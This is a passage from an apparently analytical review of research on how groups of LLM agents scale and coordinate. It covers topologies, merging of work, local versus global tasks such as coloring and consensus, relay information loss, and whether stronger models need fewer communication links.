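Qian and colleagues suggest that quality rises because more critics point out rarer problems. If each of $k$ critics notices a particular flaw with probability $p$, the chance that at least one does is $1-(1-p)^k$. If $p$ is 1%, the 15 critics in a chain of 16 actors have a 14% chance of catching the flaw, and the 120 critics in a mesh of the same size have a 70% chance. Actors followed about 93% of the critics' suggestions, so they usually fixed a flaw that a critic noticed.

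If this explanation is right, the links help mainly because each one adds another review. A chain of 121 actors would provide as many reviews as a mesh of 16, so a group limited to a chain could make up most of the loss by lengthening it, though the work would take much more time. Plain repetition was not enough, however. When Qian and colleagues gave simpler methods the same number of model calls, majority voting improved results by only 0.9% and stopped improving at about eight agents.

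Some of the growth may be due to longer artifacts. Artifacts became 7.5 times longer as the number of actors rose from 1 to 16, and Qian and colleagues acknowledge that some of their measures favor longer artifacts.

### Other studies of growing groups

Later studies have not found a single curve that describes how performance changes as groups of agents grow. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) had one to eight agents take turns discussing questions, each reading the whole conversation so far. With models of about 70 billion parameters, accuracy tended to rise and then fall as the group grew, and the best size depended on the subject and the model. With models of seven or eight billion parameters, adding agents only lowered accuracy.

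To check whether long conversations were the cause, the researchers padded every discussion to the same length with filler. Algebra scores for one of the larger models still rose from 60.8% with two agents to 72.6% with four, then fell to 64.7% with eight. But each score is based on 17 questions asked three times, so the fall amounts to four answers out of 51, which is weak support for a general law. The result is also compatible with MacNet's, because MacNet's agents never read whole conversations.

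The choice of task makes a larger difference. Kim and colleagues compared groups of agents with a single agent and found effects ranging from an 80.8% improvement on financial questions that divide into parts to a 70.0% decline on planning problems where each step depends on the one before. In *AgentsNet* (2025), success on problems that a whole network must solve together fell to nearly zero at 100 agents.

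The choice of measure matters too, because a larger group can complete more tasks while working less efficiently. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), doubling a group from 10 agents to 20 raised the number of tasks completed by OpenAI's o3-mini model from 103 to 187, while its score for pipeline efficiency fell from 95% to 47%. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a common measure, the number of agents that contribute independent evidence. Whether new agents keep adding evidence or the group hits a hard ceiling depends on one of the fitted parameters, which a builder has to estimate from a small trial.

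Extra agents may contribute more on open-ended work. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained groups of a lead agent and up to eight specialists. The lines of code a group wrote grew as $N^{0.66}$ on open-ended tasks and as $N^{0.31}$ on tasks with a fixed specification, where $N$ is the number of specialists. At these rates, eight specialists would write about 3.9 times as much code as one on open-ended tasks and 1.9 times as much on tasks with a fixed specification. But lines of code are a poor measure of quality, and on separate coding benchmarks the groups did no better than a single agent. For larger groups, Zarov and colleagues cite Anthropic's tests of 1 to 100 agents on 24-hour tasks, in which scores kept rising but by less and less.

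### Why merging is harder than voting

One MacNet experiment reversed the direction of the links between actors and changed nothing else. Reversing a star, in which one actor passes its artifact to all the others, makes all the others pass theirs to that one. Qian and colleagues found that such reversals could lower quality substantially, and that networks that spread work out generally did better than those that gather it in. Their explanation is that one actor struggles to combine several artifacts, while passing one artifact to several actors is easy.

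A star's outputs also have to be merged, because MacNet adds a final actor to any network that would otherwise end in several places. The difference between a star and a funnel may come from what the final actor receives. The versions in a star all descend from the same first draft, so they probably share a structure, while those in a funnel come from actors that started separately and may have nothing in common.

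Convergence does not always lower scores. The layered network, where many actors receive several artifacts, scored higher than the chain on sentences and short functions but lower on software projects. Its artifacts were nearly twice as long as the chain's, which may have helped its score for sentences. Combining the best parts of two sentences is fairly easy, but two programs with different data formats may have no usable combination.

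Debates avoid this difficulty by voting. But suppose one agent writes the part of a game that saves a player's progress and another writes the part that loads it. If they assume different file formats, a vote can't make the two parts work together. Someone has to notice the conflict and rewrite one of the parts.

The number of possible conflicts grows faster than the number of parts. Ten separately written parts form 45 pairs, and twenty form 190. If each pair has a 1% chance of a hidden conflict, independently of the rest, ten parts will have no conflicts 64% of the time, and twenty parts only 15%. In a real program most pairs never interact and a few interact constantly, but a large group still has many more chances to go wrong.

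Communication links between agents could make merging easier or harder. Agents who can read each other's unfinished work may spot a conflict early, when it is easier to fix, while agents with fewer links may find it only when they merge. But more communication can lead agents to start more lines of work, all of which someone has to merge. Whoever merges the work needs access to every part, so if an operator removes those links, the group can't produce a finished product.

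A group can also arrange its work so that there is less to merge. Zarov and colleagues rewarded their agents only for the group's result. During training, the share of opening plans that divided a program by component fell from 71% to 36%, while the share in which one agent wrote most of the code and others tested and reviewed it rose from 22% to 49%. This suggests that dividing the code was often not worthwhile, though Zarov and colleagues did not isolate how much the change contributed to performance. The approach is also limited by group size, since one agent writing most of the code can probably keep up with eight colleagues but not with 300.

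Some large projects require little merging of work. In OpenAI's account of the Navier–Stokes work, agents could send messages only within their own group, and the successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once. Some groups tried to prove that fluid motion always stays smooth, and others tried to prove that it can break down. The researchers used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to condense each group's most useful insights, then passed these on to other groups. One correct proof was enough, and software could check it, so the project could abandon failed attempts without fitting them together. This shows that a very large project can succeed without direct links between groups. OpenAI did not compare it with one in which every agent could message every other, so we don't know how the restriction affected the work.

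### Merging in groups of 8 to 512 agents

*Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (Venkatesh and Cui, 2026) measured how often agents merged their work as groups grew from 8 to 512 agents. The study used seven topologies, including a chain, a star, a hierarchy and a fully connected network, and analyzed more than 1.5 million interactions.

Their basic unit is a claim, any piece of reasoning an agent puts forward, such as a proposed solution. Other agents can revise a claim, contradict it, delegate part of the work it involves, or merge several claims into one. A cascade is a first claim and everything that follows from it. For example, one agent proposes a line of reasoning, a second revises it, a third contradicts it, a fourth refines the revision, and a fifth merges the two revisions with the contradiction.

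For each cascade, Venkatesh and Cui divided the number of merges by the number of steps that expanded the cascade, such as delegations and contradictions. This ratio fell from 0.21 in short cascades in small groups to 0.07 in the largest 1% of cascades in groups of 512. A single merge can combine many branches, so the ratio is not the share of branches that were merged.

Bigger merges could in principle make up for merges being rarer, but their size grew slowly. The size of the largest cascade increased as $N^{0.85}$ and that of the largest merge as $N^{0.42}$, where $N$ is now the number of agents in the group. Between 8 agents and 512, the largest cascade therefore became about 34 times bigger and the largest merge only about 6 times bigger.

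Venkatesh and Cui explain the gap by how the different steps feed on themselves. A delegation or a contradiction gives other agents something new to respond to, and those responses lead to more responses. A merge ties up existing branches and creates no new ones. Agents also preferred claims that had already attracted attention. If claim $i$ has drawn $x_i$ responses so far, the chance that an agent picks it next is

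$$P(i) = \frac{x_i^{\beta}}{\sum_j x_j^{\beta}}$$

With the fitted value of $\beta = 0.16$ for GPT-4o-mini, an agent is about twice as likely to pick a claim with 100 responses as a claim with one. Popular claims therefore keep growing, while less popular branches stay unchanged until an agent returns to them.

Among the runs with the most activity, 68% failed, and the failed runs had more contradictions and fewer merges than the successful ones. Problem difficulty could explain this, since a hard problem would cause both disagreement and failure. Venkatesh and Cui therefore tracked each cascade and intervened when merges fell too far behind, having the agents combine the latest version of every active branch and share the result. In relative terms, the success rate rose by 2.1% for question answering in a chain and by up to 12.3% for planning in densely connected groups.

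This is better evidence that poor merging causes failures, although the intervention also gave the agents a common summary, which may have helped by itself. The densely connected groups gained the most, so poor merging may hide some of the value of links between agents, as poor use of answers may have hidden it in the debates.

### How the larger groups got their work

A problem meant for eight agents would leave most of a group of 512 idle, so Venkatesh and Cui gave larger groups more work. They started with up to five tasks from a benchmark and had a language model write related tasks set in the same situation. A check then discarded tasks that only rephrased another, could not be carried out, or added nothing. Next, they randomly made some tasks depend on others. They used a formula that targeted five agents per task, so with five benchmark tasks to start from, a group of eight would get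 5 tasks and a group of 512 would get 105.

The larger groups therefore had a longer list of loosely connected tasks rather than a larger product to build. These tasks probably need less merging than the parts of a single compiler, so in that respect the experiment was easier than the work large agent organizations do.

In other respects it was harder. The main experiments used GPT-4o-mini, with further runs on Qwen 2.5 72B, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Every agent had a context window of only 4,000 tokens, too small to hold many branches at once, so some of the difficulty with merging may come from that limit. Stronger models with larger context windows might merge much better.

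The runs were also short, at 20 steps and roughly 15 interactions each (1.5 million interactions over about 98,000 runs). The published counts are also inconsistent, with the number of cascades given as 411,300 in one place and about 170,000 in another. The decline in merging is large enough that the inconsistency probably does not change its direction, but the exact figures deserve some caution.

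### What happened with fewer links

Venkatesh and Cui also report groups' success rates under four of the topologies, as percentages of tasks. These rates come closer to a direct test of premise 2.

| Model | Chain | Star | Hierarchy | Full connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 43 | 47 | 53 | 48 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 40 | 44 | 49 | 46 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 36 | 42 | 46 | 42 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 19 | 26 | 31 | 29 |

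Compared with full connection, the star lost zero to three percentage points, the chain lost five to ten, and the hierarchy gained two to five. For all four models, the hierarchy did better than full connection, and full connection did better than the chain.

The number of links cannot explain why the chain did worse than the star, because with 512 agents both have 511 links (full connection has 130,816). The length of the routes might explain it. If a message crosses one link per step, it can reach any agent in the star within two steps, but it needs 511 steps to get from one end of the chain to the other, far more than a run of 20 steps allows.

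These results suggest that a large group can lose most of its links with little drop in performance if the remaining ones keep the routes short. But full connection was a weak baseline. An agent linked to 511 others, with 4,000 tokens of context, has fewer than eight tokens for each of them, even if it reads nothing else. Agents in the largest groups could not have made much use of their links, so removing them would hurt performance less than it would for agents who could choose what to read. The success rates also average over all group sizes. A loss that was negligible with eight agents and severe with 512 could produce the same average as a constant loss, so these rates can't show whether the loss grows with group size, which is the subject of premise 2.

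MacNet is probably biased in the opposite direction, toward dense networks. Qian and colleagues report that dense networks perform better and sparse ones are more efficient as the number of actors grows. But a fully connected network of 64 actors uses 16 times as many agents in total as a chain of 64 actors, so comparing the two would overstate the value of the links. A fairer test would give both networks the same computing budget, let agents choose what to read, and repeat the comparison at each group size on a product whose parts have to fit together.

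## Tasks that need local information and tasks that need global information

How far information has to travel partly determines whether missing links do more harm as a group grows. Computer scientists studied this in ordinary computer networks long before anyone connected language models, and their results show where premise 2 is most likely to fail.

### How far information has to travel

When agents exchange messages only with their neighbors, information moves at most one link per round. A task is local if each agent needs information only from its neighbors, or from agents within a distance that hardly grows as the network gets larger. A task is global if each agent needs information from every other agent.

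Graph coloring is the standard example of a local task. Every agent picks a color, and no two linked agents may pick the same one. The colors could stand for roles, so that neighbors don't duplicate each other's work. If the best-connected agent has $\Delta$ neighbors and there are $\Delta + 1$ colors, an agent can always find a color that none of its neighbors has. But two neighbors choosing at the same time may pick the same color. If $\Delta$ stays bounded, the number of rounds needed for $n$ agents grows only as $\log^* n$, which is how many times one must take the logarithm of $n$ before the result is 1 or less. With base-2 logarithms, $\log^* n$ is 4 for both 100 and 65,536 agents.

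Consensus, in which all agents must settle on the same value, is a global task. If the value depends on what the agents knew at the start, information has to cross the network, so the number of rounds grows with its diameter.

In theory, a sparse network of 65,536 agents can do a local task about as quickly as a network of 100, as long as its links connect the agents whose choices affect each other. For a global task, the operator also has to keep the routes between agents short.

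### Five coordination problems

In *AgentsNet*, Grötschla, Müller and colleagues turned five problems of this kind into a test for language models. Three are local:

- In coloring, agents choose groups so that no two neighbors are in the same one.
- In matching, agents pair up with neighbors until no two unpaired agents are linked.
- In vertex cover, agents choose coordinators so that every link has a coordinator on at least one end, with no coordinator to spare.

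The two global tasks are consensus on 0 or 1 and leader election, in which exactly one agent must say that it is the leader.

Each agent has access to the number of agents and its neighbors' names, but not the network's shape. The main tests used 27 networks of 4, 8 or 16 agents. Small-world networks have clusters of nearby links and short routes between agents. Scale-free networks have a few hubs with many links. Delaunay networks link agents that are close together on a plane. Agents had four to six rounds for the local tasks and $2D + 1$ rounds for the global ones, where $D$ here is the diameter. A run counted as solved only if the whole network's answers were correct. The table gives the percentage of runs solved for four of the ten models.

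| Model | Coloring | Matching | Vertex cover | Leader election | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 14 | 18 | 8 | 19 | 69 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 32 | 36 | 16 | 69 | 85 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58 | 55 | 40 | 96 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62 | 75 | 73 | 89 | 99 |

The stronger models almost always reached consensus, but no model solved more than 62% of the coloring problems, which shows that a task can be hard even when it needs very little information.

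This version of consensus is also unusually easy. The agents start without any values, so they could succeed by all answering 0 without exchanging a message. A shared default fails for coloring because neighbors have to choose differently, and identical models with nearly identical instructions tend to make the same choice.

The strict scoring also explains part of the difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro's groups avoided a conflict on 96% of links, but a run fails if even one link has a conflict. The same rule makes large groups look worse. If each agent independently does its part correctly 95% of the time, 16 agents will all be correct 44% of the time, and 100 agents only 0.6% of the time. This effect probably contributed to the near-zero success that Grötschla and colleagues found at 100 agents with Gemini 2.0 Flash, on both local and global tasks. We can't tell from that decline alone how much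 harm the missing links did, because there was no fully connected group to compare with.

### The same problems at up to 100 agents

Orogat, Rostam and Mansour made that comparison in *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*. They gave the five tasks to groups of 4 to 100 agents, using one model throughout and changing only the topology. They tested the three kinds of network from the original benchmark, plus a chain, a hierarchy and a fully connected network. Agents could read messages only from their direct neighbors and had no shared file or board to get around a missing link.

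Agents reached consensus consistently only when every agent was connected to every other. When small-world and scale-free networks were large, agents agreed within clusters, but disagreements between clusters persisted to the end. Delaunay networks fragmented the most. The table shows the results for 100 agents, leaving out the chain because it would have needed too many rounds.

| Topology | Rounds for consensus | Tokens for consensus (millions) | Coloring score (%) |
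|---|---|---|---|
| Full connection | 3 | 2.6 | not run |
| Scale-free | 11 | 5.7 | 97 |
| Hierarchy | 15 | 8.3 | 98 |
| Small-world | 15 | 10.7 | 98 |
| Delaunay | 19 | 18.3 | 81 |

The coloring scores look like good news for sparse networks, but they are probably much less impressive than they seem. With a single run per setting, a score of 98% can't be a share of runs. It is most likely the share of links without a conflict, and guessing does well on that measure. If every agent picks one of the $\Delta + 1$ colors at random, the expected share of links without a conflict is

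$$1 - \frac{1}{\Delta + 1}$$

In a scale-free network whose largest hub has 20 neighbors, that is already 95%.

Coloring is also of limited use for measuring how much restricting communication hurts performance, because each link is both a channel for messages and a possible conflict. Removing a link therefore also removes the need to coordinate across it. If every agent were linked to every other, each would need its own color, and coloring would become a global task.

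In a real organization, removing the link between two agents doesn't remove the dependency between their tasks. Suppose one agent writes the checkout page of an online shop and another writes the stock records. If an operator stops them from messaging each other, both programs still have to use the same stock count. The agents then have to communicate through others, and the harm depends on how long and how reliable that route is. At most, the coloring results suggest that agents whose choices don't affect each other don't need links, even in a group of 100.

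More links can also make a local task harder, as in matching. With 50 agents, full connection scored 24%, compared with 68% for the scale-free network and 80% for the hierarchy. Each fully connected agent had 49 possible partners, all negotiating at once. But the fully connected groups had only three rounds, compared with 11 and 13 for the other two, so having fewer rounds may have caused much of the difference.

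### Why the sparse networks used more tokens

Sparse networks saved tokens in the six-agent debates, but in these consensus runs the small-world network used about four times as many tokens as the fully connected one and still failed.

The reason is the number of rounds. Orogat and colleagues set the limit at $2D + 1$, which gives three rounds for full connection and 15 for a small-world network with a diameter of 7. In the benchmark's protocol, an agent rereads its whole message history every round. If it has $d$ neighbors and each message has length $m$, its total reading over $T$ rounds is

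$$dm(1 + 2 + \dots + T) = \frac{dm\,T(T+1)}{2}$$

An agent with 99 neighbors reads the equivalent of 594 messages in three rounds, and an agent with four neighbors reads the equivalent of 480 in 15 rounds. Removing 95 of an agent's 99 links would save only about a fifth of the reading, even if all messages were equally long.

The results for chains fit this explanation well. Going from 8 agents to 16 raised the limit from 15 rounds to 31. Token use on leader election rose about eightfold, from 645,000 to 5.2 million, so each agent did roughly four times as much reading.

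Many of these tokens were unnecessary. Information can cross a network of diameter 7 in seven rounds, and stopping then would have cut the small-world network's use from 10.7 million tokens to between 2.5 and 5 million. The fully connected group could also have stopped sooner, after one round, so it would probably still have used fewer tokens.

That advantage depends on the messages being short. Agreeing on 0 or 1 takes few words, so an agent can manage to read messages from 99 other agents. When each message is a long solution or a piece of code, the amount of text each agent has to read under full connection grows much faster as agents are added.

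### Agreement by flooding

Orogat and colleagues conclude that topology, rather than agent intelligence, governs coordination, and that neither extra rounds nor a more capable model can make up for poor structure. Their topology experiment can't establish the claim about intelligence, because every agent ran on the same model. In the original benchmark, which varied the model but used the same rules and kinds of network, Claude 3.5 Haiku solved 19% of leader elections and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 96%. Orogat and colleagues also describe large Delaunay networks that ended up with a single leader, although these had long routes and failed at consensus.

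There is a more basic objection. Agents can reach consensus on any connected network, however sparse, by a simple procedure called flooding. Each agent starts with its own name and a value. In every round it sends its neighbors the alphabetically first name it has heard so far, with that agent's value, and at the end everyone adopts the value attached to the name they hold. Let $x_i(t)$ be the name agent $i$ holds after $t$ rounds, and let $N(i)$ be its neighbors. The rule is

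$$x_i(t+1) = \min\big(\{x_i(t)\} \cup \{x_j(t) : j \in N(i)\}\big)$$

where the minimum is the alphabetically first name. After $t$ rounds an agent holds the first name among all agents within $t$ links, so after $D$ rounds everyone holds the same one.

In this example, six agents, A to F, form a ring and start with the values 1, 0, 0, 1, 0 and 0. The table shows the name and value each agent holds after each round.

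| Agent | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A: 1 | A: 1 | A: 1 | A: 1 |
| B | B: 0 | A: 1 | A: 1 | A: 1 |
| C | C: 0 | B: 0 | A: 1 | A: 1 |
| D | D: 1 | C: 0 | B: 0 | A: 1 |
| E | E: 0 | D: 1 | A: 1 | A: 1 |
| F | F: 0 | A: 1 | A: 1 | A: 1 |

Agent D is three links from A and is the last to hear. The ring's diameter is 3, so a limit of $2D + 1$ rounds, where $D$ is the diameter, would give these agents seven rounds, more than twice what they need. The same rule solves leader election, since A is the only agent that never hears a name alphabetically earlier than its own.

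Now suppose each agent adopts the most common value it can see, counting its own, as debating agents often do. Let A, B, C and D start with 1 and E and F with 0. E and F each see two 0s and one 1, so they keep 0. D sees two 1s and one 0, so it keeps 1. No agent changes its value, so the ring stays split however long it runs. If every agent were linked to every other, all six would see four 1s and two 0s and would agree on 1 after one round.

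These stable splits look very much like the clusters that Orogat and colleagues observed, although that doesn't prove their agents followed a majority rule. The links and the round limit allowed agreement, so the failures must come from how the agents relayed and used information. Full connection lets a group succeed even with a poor procedure. The experiment measured the loss from restricting communication before any reorganization, and for consensus a good procedure could reduce the loss in success to zero. The delay would remain, because information can't cross the network in fewer rounds than the distance requires.

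### Whether agents can follow a protocol

Flooding works only if all agents use the same rule and pass messages on accurately. Grötschla and colleagues examined transcripts that show how this goes wrong when agents have to invent a procedure as they go. Some groups agreed on a strategy too late to carry it out. In others, agents followed their own strategies without telling their neighbors.

In one coloring run with o4-mini, an OpenAI model, an agent called Henry opened by announcing "PRIORITY: 42" and asking for the others' numbers. The numbers were meant to set the order in which agents chose colors, a standard technique in distributed computing. At least one neighbor inferred this, and Henry collected numbers from nearly all its neighbors. But several agents chose a color before their turn, and some later changed colors despite what they had announced.

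Agents also tended to believe what their neighbors told them. Four fully connected agents had nearly settled on a correct vertex cover when one wrongly announced that the network was a star with itself at the center. Two of the others changed their answers to match, even though they had already worked out the network's true shape, and the run failed. In another run, two neighbors each told the other that they were pairing with someone else. Both pairings failed, but neither agent checked again, and both ended up unpaired.

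An operator could avoid some of these failures by writing the rule into every agent's instructions, or by having ordinary software do the flooding. Either approach would work best when agents need only a small piece of information from everyone. Other global tasks are more demanding. In *When 20 Agents Fail to Sort*, by Yang, Wang and colleagues, each agent holds one segment of a list, and the group must sort the whole list. Success dropped sharply as agents were added, and the agents struggled to keep shared information consistent, adopt the same conventions and finish together. They could communicate by broadcast, direct messages or a shared store, so missing links are unlikely to be the main explanation.

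Putting one agent in charge does not reliably help either. In the data-sharing experiments of Liu and colleagues, groups did worse on complex tasks when leaders emerged spontaneously, apparently because the leader became a bottleneck. Adding links between agents may help little on tasks like these until agents get better at combining the information they receive.

### What gets lost along the way

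A name and a digit are easy to copy exactly. Most messages in an organization are longer, and agents usually rewrite them before passing them on. Suppose an agent discovers that a payment service rejects orders above $10,000 unless the customer has been verified. The next agent reports that the service has an order limit, and a third mentions some restrictions on payments. The agent handling a $12,000 order receives this last message, but can't tell from it that the customer must be verified.

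If each relay preserves a detail with probability $q$, independently of the others, the detail survives $h$ relays with probability $q^h$. At 95% per relay, it survives seven relays 70% of the time. Even at 99%, it would survive the 150 steps across half a ring of 300 agents only 22% of the time. Alternative routes improve the odds, but agents that receive conflicting versions have to work out which one is right. Long routes therefore distort detailed information as well as delay it, and extra rounds do not restore the lost accuracy.

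*MOC* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) aims to reduce this loss without redesigning the network. In the systems it studied, work passes only forward, and an agent normally sees just the output of its immediate predecessors. The method also gives each agent the original messages from agents further back. In a chain from A to B to C, C reads both A's and B's output, so it can check B's account against A's original. A small language model merges similar messages to keep the text short.

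Accuracy rose by 6.77% on a set of algebra questions with Gemma-2-27B, by 3.68% on programming problems with Qwen2.5-32B, and by only 0.82% on difficult exam questions with DeepSeek-V3.2. Reading back two steps worked best. In groups of 20 agents, the method used 1.25 million input tokens, slightly fewer than the ordinary system's 1.34 million.

This in effect links C to A, so the gains are an estimate of how much the missing link would have helped. They are modest, but every agent has the whole question, as in the debates. Losing a link would probably do more harm where a distant agent knows something that no other agent can work out.

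Sander, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, argue that agents should share only summaries. In their system, each agent finishes its part of a job and adds a short account of its work to a log that every later agent reads in full. This design and that of Guan and colleagues both avoid repeated summarizing, although they seem to contradict each other. A detail in the log is summarized only once, however many agents come later, rather than at every step as it would be in a chain.

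In tests with groups of one, three, five and seven agents on tasks in a computer terminal, accuracy peaked with five. The tests did not compare the log with a chain of relays, so the size of the log's benefit is unknown. Each agent can read every earlier agent's summary in the log, which makes it a dense network that carries little text per link.

Topology only partly determines whether information arrives. *AgentCollabBench* tests whether marked data reaches the final agent, as well as how instructions fade, how falsehoods spread and how information leaks between tasks. Across four models, topology explained a substantial share of the variance, 7% to 40%, but most of the variance had other sources.

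### Local and global needs in software work

Software projects need both local and global information. The agents writing a shopping cart and a checkout page mainly have to agree with each other, while the database format and the login system affect almost every agent. An operator could remove many links between agents working on unrelated pages, as long as decisions about the shared parts still reached the whole group.

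Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, measured how the cost of such work grows with group size. They had groups of 1 to 32 agents build eight web applications, including a shop, a library system and a birthday reminder. The roles (product manager, architect, engineer and project manager), the model (Kimi K2) and its instructions stayed the same.

Tokens per agent first fell and then rose as the group grew. The low point was at eight agents for five of the applications, at six for a movie-ticket system, and at about eight for the other two. Total token use kept rising, so a single agent always used the fewest tokens in total, although Wu and colleagues call the low point in tokens per agent the most efficient size.

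A simple model shows how both can be true. Suppose the total cost of a project with $n$ agents is $a + bn + cn^2$, where $a$ is the fixed cost of the project, $b$ the cost of each agent's own work, and $cn^2$ the cost of coordinating pairs of agents. The cost per agent is then

$$\frac{a}{n} + b + cn$$

which is lowest when $n = \sqrt{a/c}$. A low point at eight would mean that coordination costs as much as the fixed part of the project at that size, and 16 times as much with 32 agents. Wu and colleagues did not fit this formula, and other curves could have the same shape. But tokens per agent can rise only if the total grows faster than the number of agents, so coordination probably did become more expensive as the groups grew. At an equal budget, this favors restriction in large groups.

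The population experiment did not measure the quality of the applications, however. The larger groups may have built better ones, or worse.

Wu and colleagues also propose a more restricted arrangement, in which an orchestrator assigns the parts of a task to specialists and combines their results. The specialists talk directly to each other only where one part depends on another.

They tested this on five web applications with a different model, moonshot-v1-8k. The coordinated team implemented 84% of the required functions on average, compared with 51% for MetaGPT, an existing system of agents with fixed roles. But it used four times as many tokens (7,637 against 1,896) and took 136 seconds instead of 24, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of organization from the effect of more tokens and time. In a separate comparison with Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, the coordinated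 team completed 85.7% and Claude Code 82.0%. The two used about the same number of tokens, but the coordinated team took about a third longer.

The 3.7-point difference is small next to the variation in the team's own results on the equipment-borrowing application, where it scored 78% in the first comparison and 100% in the second. Neither comparison included the same team with all its links open, so the effect of the restriction itself remains unmeasured. The team also made ten or fewer model calls per application on average, so this way of working is untested at the group sizes where coordination became burdensome.

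## Whether stronger models need less communication

Most of the experiments described so far used models that are weak by late-2026 standards, such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and open models with seven or eight billion parameters. Premise 3 is that cutting links between agents still does little harm when the agents are much stronger.

### Two arguments about capability

The argument that links matter less goes like this:

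1. A stronger agent can do more of a job alone, so fewer jobs need a second agent's help.
2. When several strong agents do work together, each can better predict what the others will do without hearing from them.
3. Stronger agents write better summaries and relay them more faithfully, so a few messages over a few links can replace many.
4. Removing links therefore costs less as models improve.

The opposing argument has fewer steps:

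1. A stronger agent makes better use of what it reads. It is more likely to recognize a sound argument, or to notice that a colleague's plan conflicts with its own.
2. People give stronger agents larger jobs, whose parts depend on each other in more ways.
3. Removing links therefore costs more as models improve.

Evidence suggests that stronger agents can do more alone. *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that the advantage of groups over single agents shrinks as models improve, because newer models handle long contexts, memory and tools better. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) replaced each specialist in a group with a written skill that one agent could call on. On short benchmarks, the single agent was about as accurate as the group and used 54% fewer tokens.

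Both arguments also have formal versions, which *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) compares. Tran and Kiela argue that, with equal reasoning budgets, an agent that reads everything should do at least as well as a group whose members pass summaries, because a summary can't contain more information about the answer than the text it summarizes. This assumes that the agent's accuracy doesn't fall as its context fills up. Ao and colleagues proved, in a different model, that a group's relative advantage grows with the depth and width of the task.

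The two arguments can both be right, because the first is about a fixed job and the second is about a job that grows. Suppose ten agents each write one part of a program, and every pair of parts has to share one convention, such as a date format. If nobody communicates and each agent guesses its partner's choice correctly 90% of the time, the 45 pairs will have about 4.5 conflicts. With stronger agents that guess correctly 99% of the time, they will have about 0.5. But if the operator assigns 40 of these stronger agents a program with 40 parts, the 780 pairs will have about eight conflicts.

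Prediction also helps only when agents need to make the same choice, unlike in the coloring problems.

### Five ways to organize the same models

Kim and colleagues ran the largest controlled comparison of agent groups across models, first published in December 2025 and extended in 2026. It covers 260 configurations, each combining one model, one way of organizing the agents and one benchmark. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and ranged from Gemini 2.0 Flash to GPT-5. The six benchmarks cover financial analysis, web research, office tasks, crafting objects in Minecraft, fixing software bugs and working in a computer terminal.

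The five architectures differ mainly in who may read what:

- A single agent does everything in one context.
- In an independent group, three agents work without seeing each other's output. An aggregator joins their results together without comparing them or taking a vote.
- In a centralized group, three agents exchange messages with an orchestrator for up to five rounds, but not with each other.
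- In a decentralized group, three agents all read each other's work over three rounds of debate, with nobody in charge.
- A hybrid group has an orchestrator and also allows some messages between the other agents.

Kim and colleagues matched the architectures at an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial, but the budgets were probably less equal than that. A single agent could take at most 10 steps, while a decentralized group could take 27 (three agents, three rounds, three steps each). The single agent and the centralized group succeeded about equally often, but the single agent had about three times as many successes per thousand tokens, so the centralized group must have used about three times as many tokens in total. The extra tokens favor the groups in any comparison with a single agent.

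### What the groups lost without links

The table gives the average success rate in percent.

| Benchmark | Single | Independent | Centralized | Decentralized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35 | 55 | 63 | 61 |
| Office tasks | 63 | 56 | 62 | 66 |
| Web research | 32 | 21 | 32 | 35 |
| Minecraft crafting | 57 | 17 | 28 | 33 |
| Software bugs | 52 | 44 | 51 | 49 |
| Terminal tasks | 34 | 35 | 28 | 32 |
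| All configurations | 47 | 37 | 46 | 48 |

The 80.8% gain mentioned earlier came from the centralized group on financial analysis, and the 70.0% loss came from the independent group on crafting, both relative to a single agent. A financial question splits easily because one agent can read news about regulation while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations. Crafting a wall in Minecraft takes three steps in a fixed order (look up the recipe, place the blocks, craft), so dividing it among three agents only adds messages.

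Going from full connection (the decentralized group) to a star (the centralized group) lowered average success from 47.7% to 46.3%. This agrees with the small debates, where the arrangement of a few links made little difference. Adding some peer links to the star (the hybrid group) didn't help, and average success was 45.2%. Removing communication between the agents lowered success much more, to 37.0%.

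But most of that ten-point loss comes from the independent group's poor procedure. It never compared its three results, although a vote would have needed no messages between agents. A group without links could also give the whole job to one member, as in the single-agent column. If we let the unlinked group choose the better of the first two columns, and the linked group choose the best of all four, the loss from having no links is about eight points on financial analysis, three or four on office tasks, three on web research, and zero on the other three benchmarks. These figures are rough, because picking the best of several noisy scores favors the group with more options. They also depend on the jobs being small enough for one agent, and an organization of 300 can't hand its whole job to one member.

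### Did stronger models lose more?

One term in Kim and colleagues' equation for predicting success bears directly on premise 3. It multiplies a model's general capability by the number of messages its group sends per turn, so a negative coefficient would mean that stronger models benefit less from messages. The estimate was −0.016, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.059 to 0.027, so the data show no clear effect in either direction.

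This is a weak test, because Kim and colleagues measured message density once for each architecture and used the same value on every benchmark. Only three architectures had a value above zero. In the curve they fitted to those values, success levels off at around 0.4 messages per turn. But the curve gives a success rate of about 33% for the hybrid group, which scored 45%, so it is of little use for estimating how many messages a group needs.

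From their results on the two software benchmarks, we can compare decentralized groups with independent ones for each of nine models. Three of the models (Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini) fixed fewer than half of the software bugs when working alone. Averaged over both benchmarks, these models scored about nine points lower in decentralized groups than in independent ones. The other six scored about six points higher in decentralized groups.

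We would expect this if stronger agents make better use of what they read. But each score comes from only 20 tasks, and the pattern disappears if we rank the models by Kim and colleagues' general Intelligence Index instead of by their skill at fixing bugs. So the result is at most a hint that links matter more to agents that are better at the task.

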